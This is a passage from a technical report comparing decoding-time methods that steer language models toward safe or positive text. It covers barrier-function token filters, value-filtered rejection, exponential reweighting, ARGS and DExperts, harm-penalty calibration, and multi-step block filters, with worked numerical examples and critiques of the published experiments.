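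In the 2024 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue had Llama 3 continue the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times, adding up to 30 tokens each time. They plotted the score at each step against its change from the step before. Without a filter, the scores clustered around two levels, and some were below zero. The plain threshold removed the negative scores but left two clusters. In the one run they traced token by token with this threshold, the selected tokens often scored just above zero. At γ = 0.2 the second cluster was faint, and at γ = 0.7 only one cluster remained.

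The printed samples suggest that a text with a low positive score may not read as positive. One continuation under the plain threshold included the words "your work is too tiny", while one at γ = 0.7 included "you are already such a good one now". Miyaoka and Inoue count every filtered text as positive, but few readers would call the first one positive. They print only four samples per filter, too few to show how common such cases are.

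The effect of γ reverses if the text already scores below zero, as it might after a gloomy prompt. Suppose the current score is −0.40. With γ = 0, the next token must raise the score to at least zero. With γ = 0.5, a score of −0.20 is enough. The most lenient setting here is γ = 1, which only requires that the score not fall, although it is the strictest setting inside the safe set.

This explains an apparent contradiction with BarrierSteer, which adjusts hidden states. Tran and colleagues write that a larger α, which corresponds roughly to a smaller γ, gives a stronger correction. Their method intervenes only after a hidden state has left the learned safe region, and outside that region a small γ is the stricter setting.

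### Five candidate tokens

Suppose the current score is 0.50 and the model has five possible next tokens. The table gives each token's original probability, the score the text would have after that token, and its probability after filtering at three settings. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Original probability | New score | γ = 0 (floor 0) | γ = 0.5 (floor 0.25) | γ = 1 (floor 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
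| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.889 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.278 | 0.357 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| Permitted probability, Z | | | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| KL divergence, −ln Z | | | 0.105 | 0.357 | 0.799 |
| Average new score | | | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Only D would take the text out of the safe set, and every setting rejects it. C would leave the text just inside, so the plain threshold accepts it. The barrier rule at γ = 0.5 rejects C because the score would drop from 0.50 to 0.10 in one step. The text could still reach 0.10 more gradually, for example by going from 0.50 to 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.10.

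Without a filter, the average new score is 0.33. Raising γ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.08 to the filtered average and 0.25 to the KL divergence. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.09 to the average but 0.44 to the divergence. In this example, the second increase adds more divergence because it removes B, a likely token rejected only for being less cheerful than the text so far.

### The CBF-LLM procedure

To add one token, CBF-LLM goes through these steps:

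1. The baseline model computes the token distribution P, and the filter sorts the vocabulary from most to least probable.
2. The filter appends the most probable token to the text, runs the classifier on the result and compares the new score with the floor, γh(x).
3. If the score reaches the floor, the token joins the allowed set and keeps its original probability. Otherwise its probability becomes zero.
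4. The filter tests the next token on the list in the same way, and continues until the allowed set contains K tokens.
5. The filter divides the K probabilities by their sum, and the selector draws one of these tokens at random.

CBF-LLM tests tokens from the most probable down until K have passed, so a less probable token replaces each one it rejects. If it tested only the K most probable tokens, it might have just a few left to choose from. The experiments set K to 30, so the filter tests 30 tokens if all of them pass and about 300 if only one in ten passes.

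In the five-token example with K = 3, the filter at γ = 0 accepts A, B and C and stops before it reaches E. At γ = 0.5, it rejects C and D, so E becomes the third accepted token, although ordinary top-3 sampling would have excluded it.

The search can therefore accept poor candidates that top-K sampling is meant to exclude, and rescaling then makes them more likely. If the 30 accepted tokens had a combined original probability of only 2%, a token whose probability was 0.1% now has a probability of 5%. A high γ makes such a deep search more likely. That may be another reason, besides the classifier's training on tweets, why the string of hashtags that Miyaoka and Inoue obtained at γ = 1 ended in the meaningless "#eaa". An operator could reject all tokens below some minimum probability, but would then run out of candidates more often.

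### Why deleting and rescaling is the smallest change

As mentioned earlier, deleting the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that obeys the rule.

To prove this, let Z be the total probability that P gives to the permitted tokens. Let P* be the rescaled distribution, with P*[t] = P[t]/Z for permitted tokens and zero for forbidden tokens. The theorem compares P* with every distribution Q that gives forbidden tokens no probability.

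Einbinder and colleagues have the shorter proof. Take any such Q. For every permitted token, P[t] equals Z times P*[t], so

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q[t] ln( Q[t] / (Z P*[t]) )
= Σ Q[t] ln( Q[t] / P*[t] ) − ln Z · Σ Q[t]
= D(Q‖P*) − ln Z

The last line follows because the probabilities in Q sum to 1. The term −ln Z is the same for every Q, so the choice of Q affects only D(Q‖P*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore −ln Z, reached at Q = P*.

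The fact that a KL divergence is never negative follows from the inequality ln y ≤ y − 1. With y = P*[t]/Q[t], it gives

−D(Q‖P*) = Σ Q[t] ln( P*[t] / Q[t] ) ≤ Σ (P*[t] − Q[t]) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the tokens to which Q gives some probability.

Miyaoka and Inoue reach the same result by calculus. They minimise the divergence, using a Lagrange multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1. For each permitted token, setting the derivative to zero gives ln(Q[t]/P[t]) + 1 + λ = 0, so Q[t] is P[t] times e^−(1+λ). This factor is the same for every permitted token, so it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to 1.

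In the example at γ = 0.5, the rescaled distribution over A, B and E has a divergence of 0.357. Giving each of the three tokens a probability of one third would raise it to 0.668, and the increase of 0.311 equals the divergence between the equal distribution and the rescaled one. Always choosing A would raise it to 0.916. Rescaling gives a lower divergence because it preserves the tokens' relative probabilities, so A remains 1.6 times as likely as B.

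Tran and colleagues criticise barrier filters based on text classifiers for relying on constrained optimisation during generation, which they expect to be slow. For CBF-LLM, however, the theorem reduces the optimisation to deleting the rejected tokens and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum. The slow step is running the classifier on every candidate token.

### Where the minimum no longer holds

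The theorem covers the whole set of permitted tokens, but the published procedure keeps only the first K of them. Dropping the others changes the model's distribution more than necessary. With γ = 0 and K = 2, the filter in the example would keep only A and B. Their combined probability is 0.65, which gives a divergence of 0.431 instead of 0.105. With K = 30, the difference depends on the total probability of the permitted tokens after the thirtieth.

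Making the smallest change at each step also does not always produce the smallest change over a whole response. Suppose a model chooses between two openings with equal probability and then adds one more token. Permitted choices hold 90% of the probability for that token after the first opening, but only 10% after the second. If both openings pass the test, the filter leaves them equally likely and deletes choices only at the next token. The divergence over both tokens is the average of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.1, or 1.20.

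A method that could compare complete texts would choose the first opening nine times in ten. Half of the original probability lies on acceptable complete texts, so the method's divergence would be −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A value function captures part of this advantage because it gives the second opening a value of 0.1, so any threshold above 0.1 would reject that opening at the start.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model writing about the cost of a 30-year loan can follow the rule at every token and still reach "fixed mortg", where hardly any sensible continuation remains.

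Miyaoka and Inoue also mention a softer requirement, in which the next token only has to satisfy the rule with probability δ, where δ is below 1. They do not give the solution, but it follows from the same reasoning. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of at least δ, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it scales them up to a total of δ and scales the forbidden tokens down to 1 − δ. In the example at γ = 0.5, setting δ to 0.9 reduces the divergence from 0.357 to 0.116. The operator would have to accept a forbidden token at one step in ten, which is a lot for a response of several hundred tokens.

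### Value-filtered decoding and redrawing

Value-filtered decoding applies a threshold rule to the value function. A token passes only if

V(x ⊕ t) ≥ c

where c is a fixed level between 0 and 1. The current value doesn't affect the test. If c is 0.5, a token that would take the value from 0.95 to 0.55 passes, while one that would take it from 0.48 to 0.49 fails. The barrier rule at γ = 0.8, applied to the same values, would do the opposite.

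With an exact value function, unlike a sentiment score, the current value is the average of the possible next values, so at least one token has a value no lower than the current one. If the current value is at least c, that token passes. The barrier rule would also always leave at least one token if it used an exact V, even at γ = 1. Real filters use a learned estimate of V, so neither guarantee holds for them.

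Einbinder and colleagues apply their rule without sorting the vocabulary. The baseline model draws a token as usual, and the scorer rates the extended text. The filter keeps the token in the response if it passes; otherwise, it discards the token and draws again from the same distribution.

This produces exactly the rescaled distribution P*. A permitted token t can come up on the first draw, with probability P[t]. It can also come up on the second draw after one rejection, with probability (1 − Z)P[t], or on the third after two, and so on:

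P[t] + (1 − Z)P[t] + (1 − Z)²P[t] + … = P[t]/Z

The filter never has to calculate Z. This is convenient because, as Lipkin and colleagues note, vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens.

Redrawing takes 1/Z draws on average. The barrier rule could use the same sampling method, and for the three settings in the five-token example it would need 1.1, 1.4 and 2.2 draws. Since the KL divergence is −ln Z, the expected number of draws is e raised to the power of the divergence, so it grows exponentially with the size of the change. When the baseline model already behaves well, the first token usually passes and the filter needs only one test. CBF-LLM's published procedure needs at least K tests per token however well the model behaves. In practice, Einbinder and colleagues draw a batch of candidates at once and accept the first that passes, so some of the tests may be unnecessary.

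Redrawing is wasteful when a single forbidden token has most of the probability. If the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 0.95 and every other token is permitted, the filter needs 20 draws on average, and 19 of them produce the same rejected token. Adaptive rejection sampling, the established technique on which Lipkin and colleagues build, removes each rejected token before drawing again. If the first draw is rejected, the second is certain to succeed, so the average falls from 20 draws to 1.95. Removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, so the accepted token still follows P*.

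More generally, if the permitted tokens have total probability Z, a forbidden token with probability p is drawn before any of them with probability p/(p + Z). Thousands of very rare forbidden tokens therefore add little to the expected number of tests. Most of the tests come from the few forbidden tokens that are about as likely as all the permitted tokens together. Lipkin and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as writing database queries and designing molecules, where a program can check the rules exactly, but not with a learned safety score. Einbinder and colleagues draw every candidate from the unchanged distribution, so their filter could probably save some tests by removing each rejected token before drawing again.

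### Two notations for the same rule

Readers who compare the CBF-LLM papers will find the setting written in two ways. The 2024 paper uses α, the largest share of the score that one token may remove:

h(x ⊕ t) − h(x) ≥ −α h(x)

The 2025 paper substitutes γ = 1 − α, which gives the form used above. The robotics literature instead uses γ for the 2024 paper's α. Zeng and colleagues do this, and so does *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), in which a smaller γ keeps the robot further from the boundary.

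| Rule for a text in the safe set | γ in the 2025 paper | α in the 2024 paper, γ in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold at zero | 0 | 1 |
| Milder barrier setting tested in 2024 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stricter barrier setting tested in 2024 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score may never fall | 1 | 0 |

The change of symbol from α to γ seems to have caused a mistake in the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper correctly describes α = 1 as equivalent to its "Blacklist" filter, the plain threshold. The 2025 paper advises against setting γ to 1 and calls that setting "equivalent to the Blocklist", but its own formula gives the blocklist at γ = 0. The advice still makes sense, because γ = 1 rejects far more tokens than any other setting in the experiments.

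The 2025 paper also labels one of its later experiments α = 0.8. By the paper's definition this means γ = 0.2, a mild setting, but the label could be another slip for γ = 0.8. In the 2024 paper, the inequality sign in the filter's formula points the wrong way. Taken literally, the formula would keep the tokens that lower the score too much and delete the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue's step-by-step procedure in the same paper has the correct sign.

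## Reweighting tokens instead of rejecting them

A rejection rule gives each candidate token a yes or a no. If two tokens pass, it makes no difference that one scored far higher. Exponential reweighting uses the size of the score. It raises the probability of high-scoring tokens, lowers that of low-scoring ones and deletes nothing:

Q[t] = P[t] · exp(λu[t]) / W

Here u[t] is the score the text would have after token t, and the operator sets λ, the strength of the reweighting. W is the sum of P[t] · exp(λu[t]) over the vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0, the new probabilities equal the original ones.

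Only the differences between scores affect the token probabilities. If one token scores 0.75 more than another, setting λ = 2 multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Adding 0.3 to every score would have no effect. The rule therefore has no cutoff score and cannot run out of permitted tokens, but it also cannot detect when every candidate at a step is bad.

### The best trade between score and change

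Reweighting is the best compromise between a high average score and a small change to the model. Suppose the operator wants the distribution Q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

λ Σ Q[t]u[t] − D(Q‖P)

The first term rewards a high average score and the second penalises distance from the baseline model. Write P_λ for the reweighted distribution. Since P[t] equals W · P_λ[t] · exp(−λu[t]), the KL divergence splits into three parts:

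D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_λ) + λ Σ Q[t]u[t] − ln W

Substituting this into the operator's quantity cancels the average score and leaves ln W − D(Q‖P_λ). Only the divergence D(Q‖P_λ) depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when Q = P_λ. The argument is nearly the same as the one for deleting and rescaling.

The table applies the formula to the five-token example used for the rejection rules.

| Token | New score | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
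|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.400 | 0.563 | 0.715 | 0.792 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.128 | 0.041 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.114 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.163 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.093 | 0.349 | 0.642 |
| Average new score | | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At λ = 2, reweighting does better on both measures than the plain threshold, which reached an average score of 0.38 with a divergence of 0.105. Likewise, at λ = 5 reweighting does slightly better than the barrier rule at γ = 0.5, which reached 0.46 with a divergence of 0.357.

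But a high average can still leave some probability on unsafe tokens. Token D, which every rejection rule in the example removes, keeps about 3% of the probability at λ = 2. Over ten steps like this one, the model would pick such a token at least once in about 27% of responses. A larger λ makes D rarer, but it also favours E, to which the model gave a low probability. As λ grows without limit, E's probability approaches 1.

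Einbinder and colleagues derive the formula from a slightly different problem, that of finding the smallest change to the token probabilities that raises the average score at a step to at least c. In their solution, λ varies by step. It is zero if the model's average is already at least c, and otherwise just large enough to reach c. In the example, λ would be zero for c = 0.30 and about 2 for c = 0.43. They also prove that if the average score is at least c at every step, and the value function is exact, the finished response is safe with probability at least c. In practice, methods usually fix λ in advance, which is simpler but changes the probabilities at every step where the candidates' scores differ.

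### Where the score comes from

The formula works with any score, and the main methods differ mostly in which score they use. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a learned scorer in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* to predict the reward of the finished response from an unfinished one. They trained it in two ways. The first, based on FUDGE, uses whole responses from the baseline model, much as Einbinder and colleagues later did. The second, CD-Q, moves the scorer's estimate at each position towards the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the baseline model's probabilities. It uses an actual reward only at the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from text that the baseline model didn't write, though it still needs that model's next-token probabilities.

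The experiments used a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. When the goal was to write longer replies, token-by-token reweighting produced longer replies than fine-tuning at the same KL divergence. When the goal was to be helpful and harmless, it made little difference. The scorer may have been too weak for this harder goal. Given two responses, it picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it. Choosing between blocks of several tokens worked better than reweighting one token at a time.

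The same scorer also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without further training, although Mudgal and colleagues tested this only on blocks. Their scorer is a separate language model that takes text as input, whereas Einbinder and colleagues' value function takes one model's hidden states. The transfer to larger models suggests that, at least within one family of models, a scorer can depend less on its baseline model than the definition of a value function implies.

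FUDGE itself multiplies each token's probability by the predicted chance of success, so Q[t] is proportional to P[t] · V(x ⊕ t). This is exponential reweighting with ln V as the score and λ = 1. If V is exact, then by Bayes' rule the result is the same as drawing complete responses and discarding the unsafe ones. In the earlier "You are clumsy" example, this raises "but" from 40% to 82% and lowers "and" from 60% to 18%. The 18% chance of "and" does no harm, because the filter then steers the text after it towards the few endings that succeed.

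If the score is V itself, as in Controlled Decoding, which uses an expected reward, a token with V = 0 keeps some probability. V lies between 0 and 1, so at λ = 2 the best possible token gains a factor of only e², or about 7.4, over the worst. If the score is ln V, a token with V = 0 gets zero probability. But small errors in low values of V then have a large effect. At λ = 1, an estimate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 cuts the token's probability by a factor of ten before rescaling, though the two estimates are almost equal.

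*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a reward model to score tokens. In the version that Einbinder and colleagues describe, the selection is deterministic. The program takes the K most probable tokens, adds w times the score to each token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. With w = 1, the totals for A and E in the example are 0.95 and 0.65, so the program picks A. It picks E once w exceeds 7.

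*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the logarithm of the probability in the ARGS type of rule. The token with the highest total is then also the most probable token after exponential reweighting, and w would have to exceed about 42 for E to be chosen. The two formulas therefore need very different weights to choose the same token.

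In the original tests, Khanov and colleagues reported that ARGS earned an average reward 19.56% higher than the ordinary model, with greedy selection used for both. GPT-4 rated the ARGS output better than or equal to the ordinary model's 64.33% of the time. The higher reward mainly shows that the search found text the reward model scored highly. The GPT-4 ratings give some independent support, but the reported figure combines wins and ties. ARGS also has the problem with partial responses described earlier.

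*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two small language models instead of a separate classifier. An "expert" is trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text. The method multiplies P[t] by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a power α that sets the strength, and then rescales. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08, the ratio is one quarter, so with α = 2 the token's weight falls to a sixteenth of its original value before rescaling.

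In the terms used above, the score is the logarithm of that ratio. Each small model scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, so the method doesn't have to run a classifier on every candidate. It resembles GeDi, but uses two small models instead of one. Liu and colleagues reported that it reduced toxicity and controlled sentiment better than earlier methods, in both automatic and human evaluations. They could also steer GPT-3, then one of the largest models, with much smaller models. However, the ratio only compares the probabilities that the two small models give a word, and doesn't estimate the chance that the finished response will be safe.

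### Putting a price on harm

An operator usually wants responses to be helpful as well as safe. Reweighting can combine the two goals by adding their scores, but somebody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a reduction in harm. Chittepu and colleagues propose a way to calculate this. They train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, then score each response by

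r − μc

The number μ sets how heavily harm is penalized. (It is written λ in the paper, but λ here already stands for the strength of reweighting.) The operator sets τ, the highest acceptable average harm, and the method finds the value of μ that meets this limit with the least loss. The name "Lagrangian" comes from the standard technique of turning a limit into a penalty.

Suppose the baseline model has two equally likely responses to a prompt. The harmful one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With a reweighting strength of 1 and no penalty on cost, the harmful response gets 73% of the probability, and the average cost is 0.46. With a penalty weight of 0.5, both responses have a net score of 1.5, so they are equally likely and the average cost is zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the harmful response falls to 27% and the average cost to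 −0.46. An operator who limits the average cost to zero should therefore set the penalty weight to 0.5.

Raising the penalty for harm never raises the average harm score, so a computer can find the right penalty by binary search, repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, with 20 responses to each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data and chose a penalty near the top of the range of results, in case real users' prompts were riskier. This took about two minutes.

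You can also tell from the penalty weight when a safety limit is unrealistic. With Llama 3.2 3B, selecting the best of 20 complete responses without any penalty gave an average harm score of −3.50, where lower is safer. Meeting a limit of −4 required a weight of 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17. A limit of −5 was unattainable because the model didn't generate enough safe responses to select from.

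This calculation applies to complete responses, and Chittepu and colleagues describe their penalty for harm as a heuristic when it is applied to single tokens. To reweight complete responses correctly, the program would have to average over every possible continuation of each candidate token, which token-level methods only approximate. The budget limits only the average harm, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

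The tests compared several ways of applying the combined score on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. Choosing the best of 20 complete responses gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that left the model's weights unchanged. The three token-level methods were ARGS, a variant of ARGS whose reward model learns from partial responses, and CD-Q. According to separate reward and cost models, all three made Llama's responses less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three, which fits its use of a predicted final reward. Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method that also separates reward from cost, did best overall.

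The result is discouraging for token-level reweighting, but not decisive. Chittepu and colleagues tested these methods at only one strength, 2, and a weaker setting might have preserved more helpfulness. They also wrote their own version of CD-Q because no public code existed.

A second evaluation, by GPT-4o-mini, found that the penalty hardly affected the best-of-20 responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two separate evaluation models, so it may have been rating general quality both times. That is plausible, but the penalty may also produce differences that a cost model detects and a general reader barely notices. The group that released the two evaluation models also released BeaverTails, the dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues trained their own reward and cost models,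 so the two sets of models may share some errors.

### How scoring errors affect each rule

Einbinder and colleagues prefer rejection partly because no scorer is exact. With a threshold rule, an error changes the outcome only if it moves a token across the threshold. Reweighting uses every score, so every error changes the probabilities, and the exponential can magnify it. Overrating one token by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 2.7 at λ = 10, but by only 1.2 at λ = 2.

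A threshold rule ignores how far a token's value is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps tokens with values of 0.51 and 0.99 and treats them the same, but rejects one at 0.49. At λ = 2, reweighting multiplies the odds of the 0.99 token relative to the 0.51 token by 2.6, and barely changes the odds between the 0.51 and 0.49 tokens. Reweighting seems more sensible if the values are only estimates.

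Einbinder and colleagues work out how far errors can move each rule in the worst case. They assume that no score is wrong by more than η and measure the effect by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that ends up on the wrong tokens. For the threshold rule, let Z be the original probability of all the tokens that should pass. Let M₊ be the probability of those that should pass by less than η, which an error could remove, and M₋ that of tokens that should fail by no more than η, which an error could let in. The worst case is the larger of two fractions:

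max{ M₊/Z, M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋) }

The first is the damage from wrongly removing every token just above the threshold, and the second is the damage from wrongly admitting every token just below it. Both are zero if no token is within η of the threshold.

For reweighting, the distance is at most

tanh(λη/2)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows. The limit therefore depends only on the strength and the size of the error, not on where the scores lie. Some sets of tokens reach this limit exactly. The next table compares the two results in the five-token example, with the threshold at zero.

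| Largest scoring error, η | Threshold rule | Reweighting, λ = 2 (at most) | Reweighting, λ = 10 (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Small errors don't affect the threshold rule, because the token nearest the threshold, C, scores 0.10. Once errors are large enough to remove C, the distance jumps to 0.22, which is worse than the limit for mild reweighting. Scoring errors can do the most damage under strong reweighting, which has by far the highest limits. An operator needs a λ of about 10 to make D almost impossible, so the case against soft rules is strongest when the operator wants to use them to effectively ban a token.

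CARDS, a 2025 method, combines elements of rejecting and reweighting. The token-level form that Einbinder and colleagues tested always accepts a token whose value reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the probability of acceptance falls exponentially with the size of the shortfall. With their settings, a token 0.1 below the threshold is accepted 37% of the time, and one 0.3 below is accepted 5% of the time. The threshold rises steadily during the response.

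Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the threshold rule picks tokens with a higher true value than reweighting does. The proof assumes errors that push every score towards the threshold by the same amount. In 20 simulated cases with a 50-token vocabulary, half with these errors and half with random ones, the threshold rule did better every time.

But the comparison favors the threshold rule, because that rule requires every token to reach c, while the reweighting rule only has to reach c on average. Even with perfect scores, the threshold rule would select tokens with higher values and change the model more. If both rules had perfect scores and were allowed the same KL divergence, the result at the start of this section implies that reweighting would do at least as well.

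### Tests on three safety datasets

Einbinder and colleagues compared value-filtered decoding with ordinary generation, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS. They used three baseline models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and prompts from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Every steering method used the same learned value function, so the tests compare decoding rules rather than value functions.

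In one experiment, they added random noise to the value estimates and measured the share of responses that a judge model labelled harmless. The table shows this share without a filter, with the filter but no added noise, and with the filter at the highest noise level. At that level, the standard deviation of the noise was twice the normal variation of the estimates within a response.

| Dataset | No filter | Value-filtered, no noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Value-filtered, most noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
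|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.870 |

Value-filtered decoding had the higher share in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. Without noise, only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is large compared with the standard errors, which are about two to three percentage points. The differences of three and four points on the other datasets could easily be due to chance.

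The choice of settings matters more. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths that Einbinder and colleagues tried elsewhere in the paper. Even when one token is certain to lead to a safe response and another to an unsafe one, that strength raises the odds of the safe token over the unsafe one by only 22%. They chose the settings so that both methods would meet roughly the same level c, one for every token and the other on average. These settings suit their theorem but don't show how safe Controlled Decoding can be.

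Controlled Decoding's low strength also makes the result about noise harder to interpret. By the tanh formula, an error of 0.3 can move at most 3% of the probability when λ is 0.2, so noise could hardly have hurt Controlled Decoding at any one step, and its harmlessness did stay fairly steady. Value-filtered decoding lost six points on PKU-SafeRLHF at the highest noise level and more than eight at the level below it. It kept its lead, but the experiment doesn't show that it is less sensitive to errors than reweighting of comparable strength.

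Einbinder and colleagues made a fairer comparison by plotting curves as they varied each method's setting, with λ from 0.2 to 10 for Controlled Decoding. At similar levels of harmlessness, value-filtered decoding stayed closer in meaning to the baseline model's responses than the other methods did. It balanced helpfulness and harmlessness about as well as the other methods or somewhat better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The evidence for rejection is therefore stronger on preserving the model's behaviour than on safety.

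The same judge labelled the value function's training data and graded these results, which gives all the steering methods an advantage over ordinary generation. The advantage may be larger for methods that follow the value function more strictly, because they also follow the judge's mistakes more strictly.

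## Looking several tokens ahead, rewinding and stopping

A filter that checks one token at a time can accept a harmless token that the model usually follows with something unacceptable. Some methods address this by checking several tokens together, or by deleting unacceptable text and generating a replacement. Many deployed systems take a cruder approach, using a classifier to check the response as the model writes it and stop it if necessary.

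### Two openings that look equally good

Suppose a model answers customer complaints and the operator wants every reply to be polite. For simplicity, each reply has two tokens. The first is "Sorry" or "Look", with equal probability. The model's reply is polite 90% of the time after "Sorry" and 10% of the time after "Look". This report used the same proportions earlier to show that the smallest change at each step may not be the smallest change overall.

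Neither opening is rude, so a filter that scores only the text so far accepts both. At the second token, it deletes the rude endings and rescales the probabilities of the polite ones.

| First token | Share of the model's replies | Share of those that are polite | Share after filtering each token | Share among all polite replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Look | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

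The filtered model opens half of its replies with "Look", although only a tenth of the unfiltered model's polite replies begin that way. After "Look", the filter has to multiply the probability of each allowed ending by ten, so endings that were unlikely without the filter become common.

This also makes the filter more vulnerable to its own mistakes. Suppose the scorer misses one rude ending in ten. After "Sorry", about 1% of the filtered replies are rude. After "Look", polite endings have a probability of 0.10 and missed rude ones 0.09, so 47% of the filtered replies are rude. Since the filter uses each opening half the time, 24% of all replies are rude. If the same scorer judged complete two-token replies and the model redrew rejected ones from the start, 9% would be rude, because the scorer would reject most replies that began with "Look".

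Testing pairs also requires fewer tokens in this example. Half of all pairs pass, so the model draws two pairs on average, or four tokens. If it keeps the first token and redraws only the second, it needs 6.6 tokens on average, because it takes ten attempts to find a polite ending after "Look". The advantage disappears with long blocks. If each token has a 10% chance of spoiling its block, the model generates about 1.4 tokens for every one it keeps with 3-token blocks, and about 24 with 30-token blocks.

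A value function could reject "Look" at the start, but the operator has to train one. A filter that tests blocks of tokens can let the model write the next few words and then check the text with an ordinary classifier.

### Multi-step CBF-LLM

Miyaoka and Inoue extended CBF-LLM in this way because the single-step version rejects remarks such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before they reach the compliment. The multi-step version adds H tokens at a time:

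1. The baseline model writes a block of H tokens, drawing each one as usual, with no test in between.
2. The filter scores the text with the whole block added. It keeps the block if the score is at least γ times the score before the block.
3. The model and filter repeat these two steps until they have K acceptable blocks.
4. The program picks one of the K blocks at random, with chances proportional to the probability that the baseline model gave each block, and adds it to the text.

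The probability of a block is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the block has a probability of 0.04.

The filter checks the score only at the end of each block, so the score may fall below zero in between. How long it can stay there depends on the horizon H, the number of tokens in a block. Miyaoka and Inoue tested only H = 3, but in the "clumsy" sentence at least eight tokens follow "You are", counting punctuation. With H = 3, the first block after "You are" would be "clumsy, but", which would probably still score as negative. A horizon of eight would cover the whole remark, but only if a block happened to start at "clumsy".

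The same γ is also stricter when applied to a block of tokens than to each token. With γ = 0.2, three single steps can reduce the score to 0.008 of its starting value, while one block of three tokens can reduce it only to 0.2 of that value. A single-step filter would need a γ of about 0.58 to match the block rule's limit over three tokens.

Step 4 uses the model's probabilities a second time, favouring likely blocks that already turn up more often in step 1. Suppose that only two blocks can pass and that the model is three times as likely to write one as the other. With K = 1, the filter chooses the likelier block 75% of the time, which is its correct share among acceptable blocks. With K = 2 the share is 84%, and it approaches 90% as K grows. For large K, the filter in effect squares the probabilities, as halving the temperature would if it applied to whole blocks.

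A larger K makes the text more predictable and generation slower, but it doesn't make the text more compliant, because all K candidates have already passed the test. With K = 1, the method would redraw blocks until one passed, which gives exactly the rescaled distribution over acceptable blocks. The published evaluation started at K = 2.

### The comparison with blockwise best-of-K

The comparison method was blockwise best-of-K, from Mudgal and colleagues' work on Controlled Decoding. The baseline model generates K candidate blocks of H tokens each, and the program adds the highest-scoring block to the text. There is no minimum score, so the program adds a block even if all K are bad.

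Miyaoka and Inoue tested both methods with blocks of three tokens, using the sentiment function and 50 openings from their single-step test. They had chosen positive openings that Llama 3, without a filter, had continued into non-positive text. They give the barrier setting as α = 0.8, which corresponds to γ = 0.2 if the label is right.

| K | Method | Share of non-positive texts | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
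|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Multi-step CBF-LLM | 0.00 | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Blockwise best-of-K | 0.30 | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | Multi-step CBF-LLM | 0.00 | 0.718 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Blockwise best-of-K | 0.02 | 0.695 | 0.655 |
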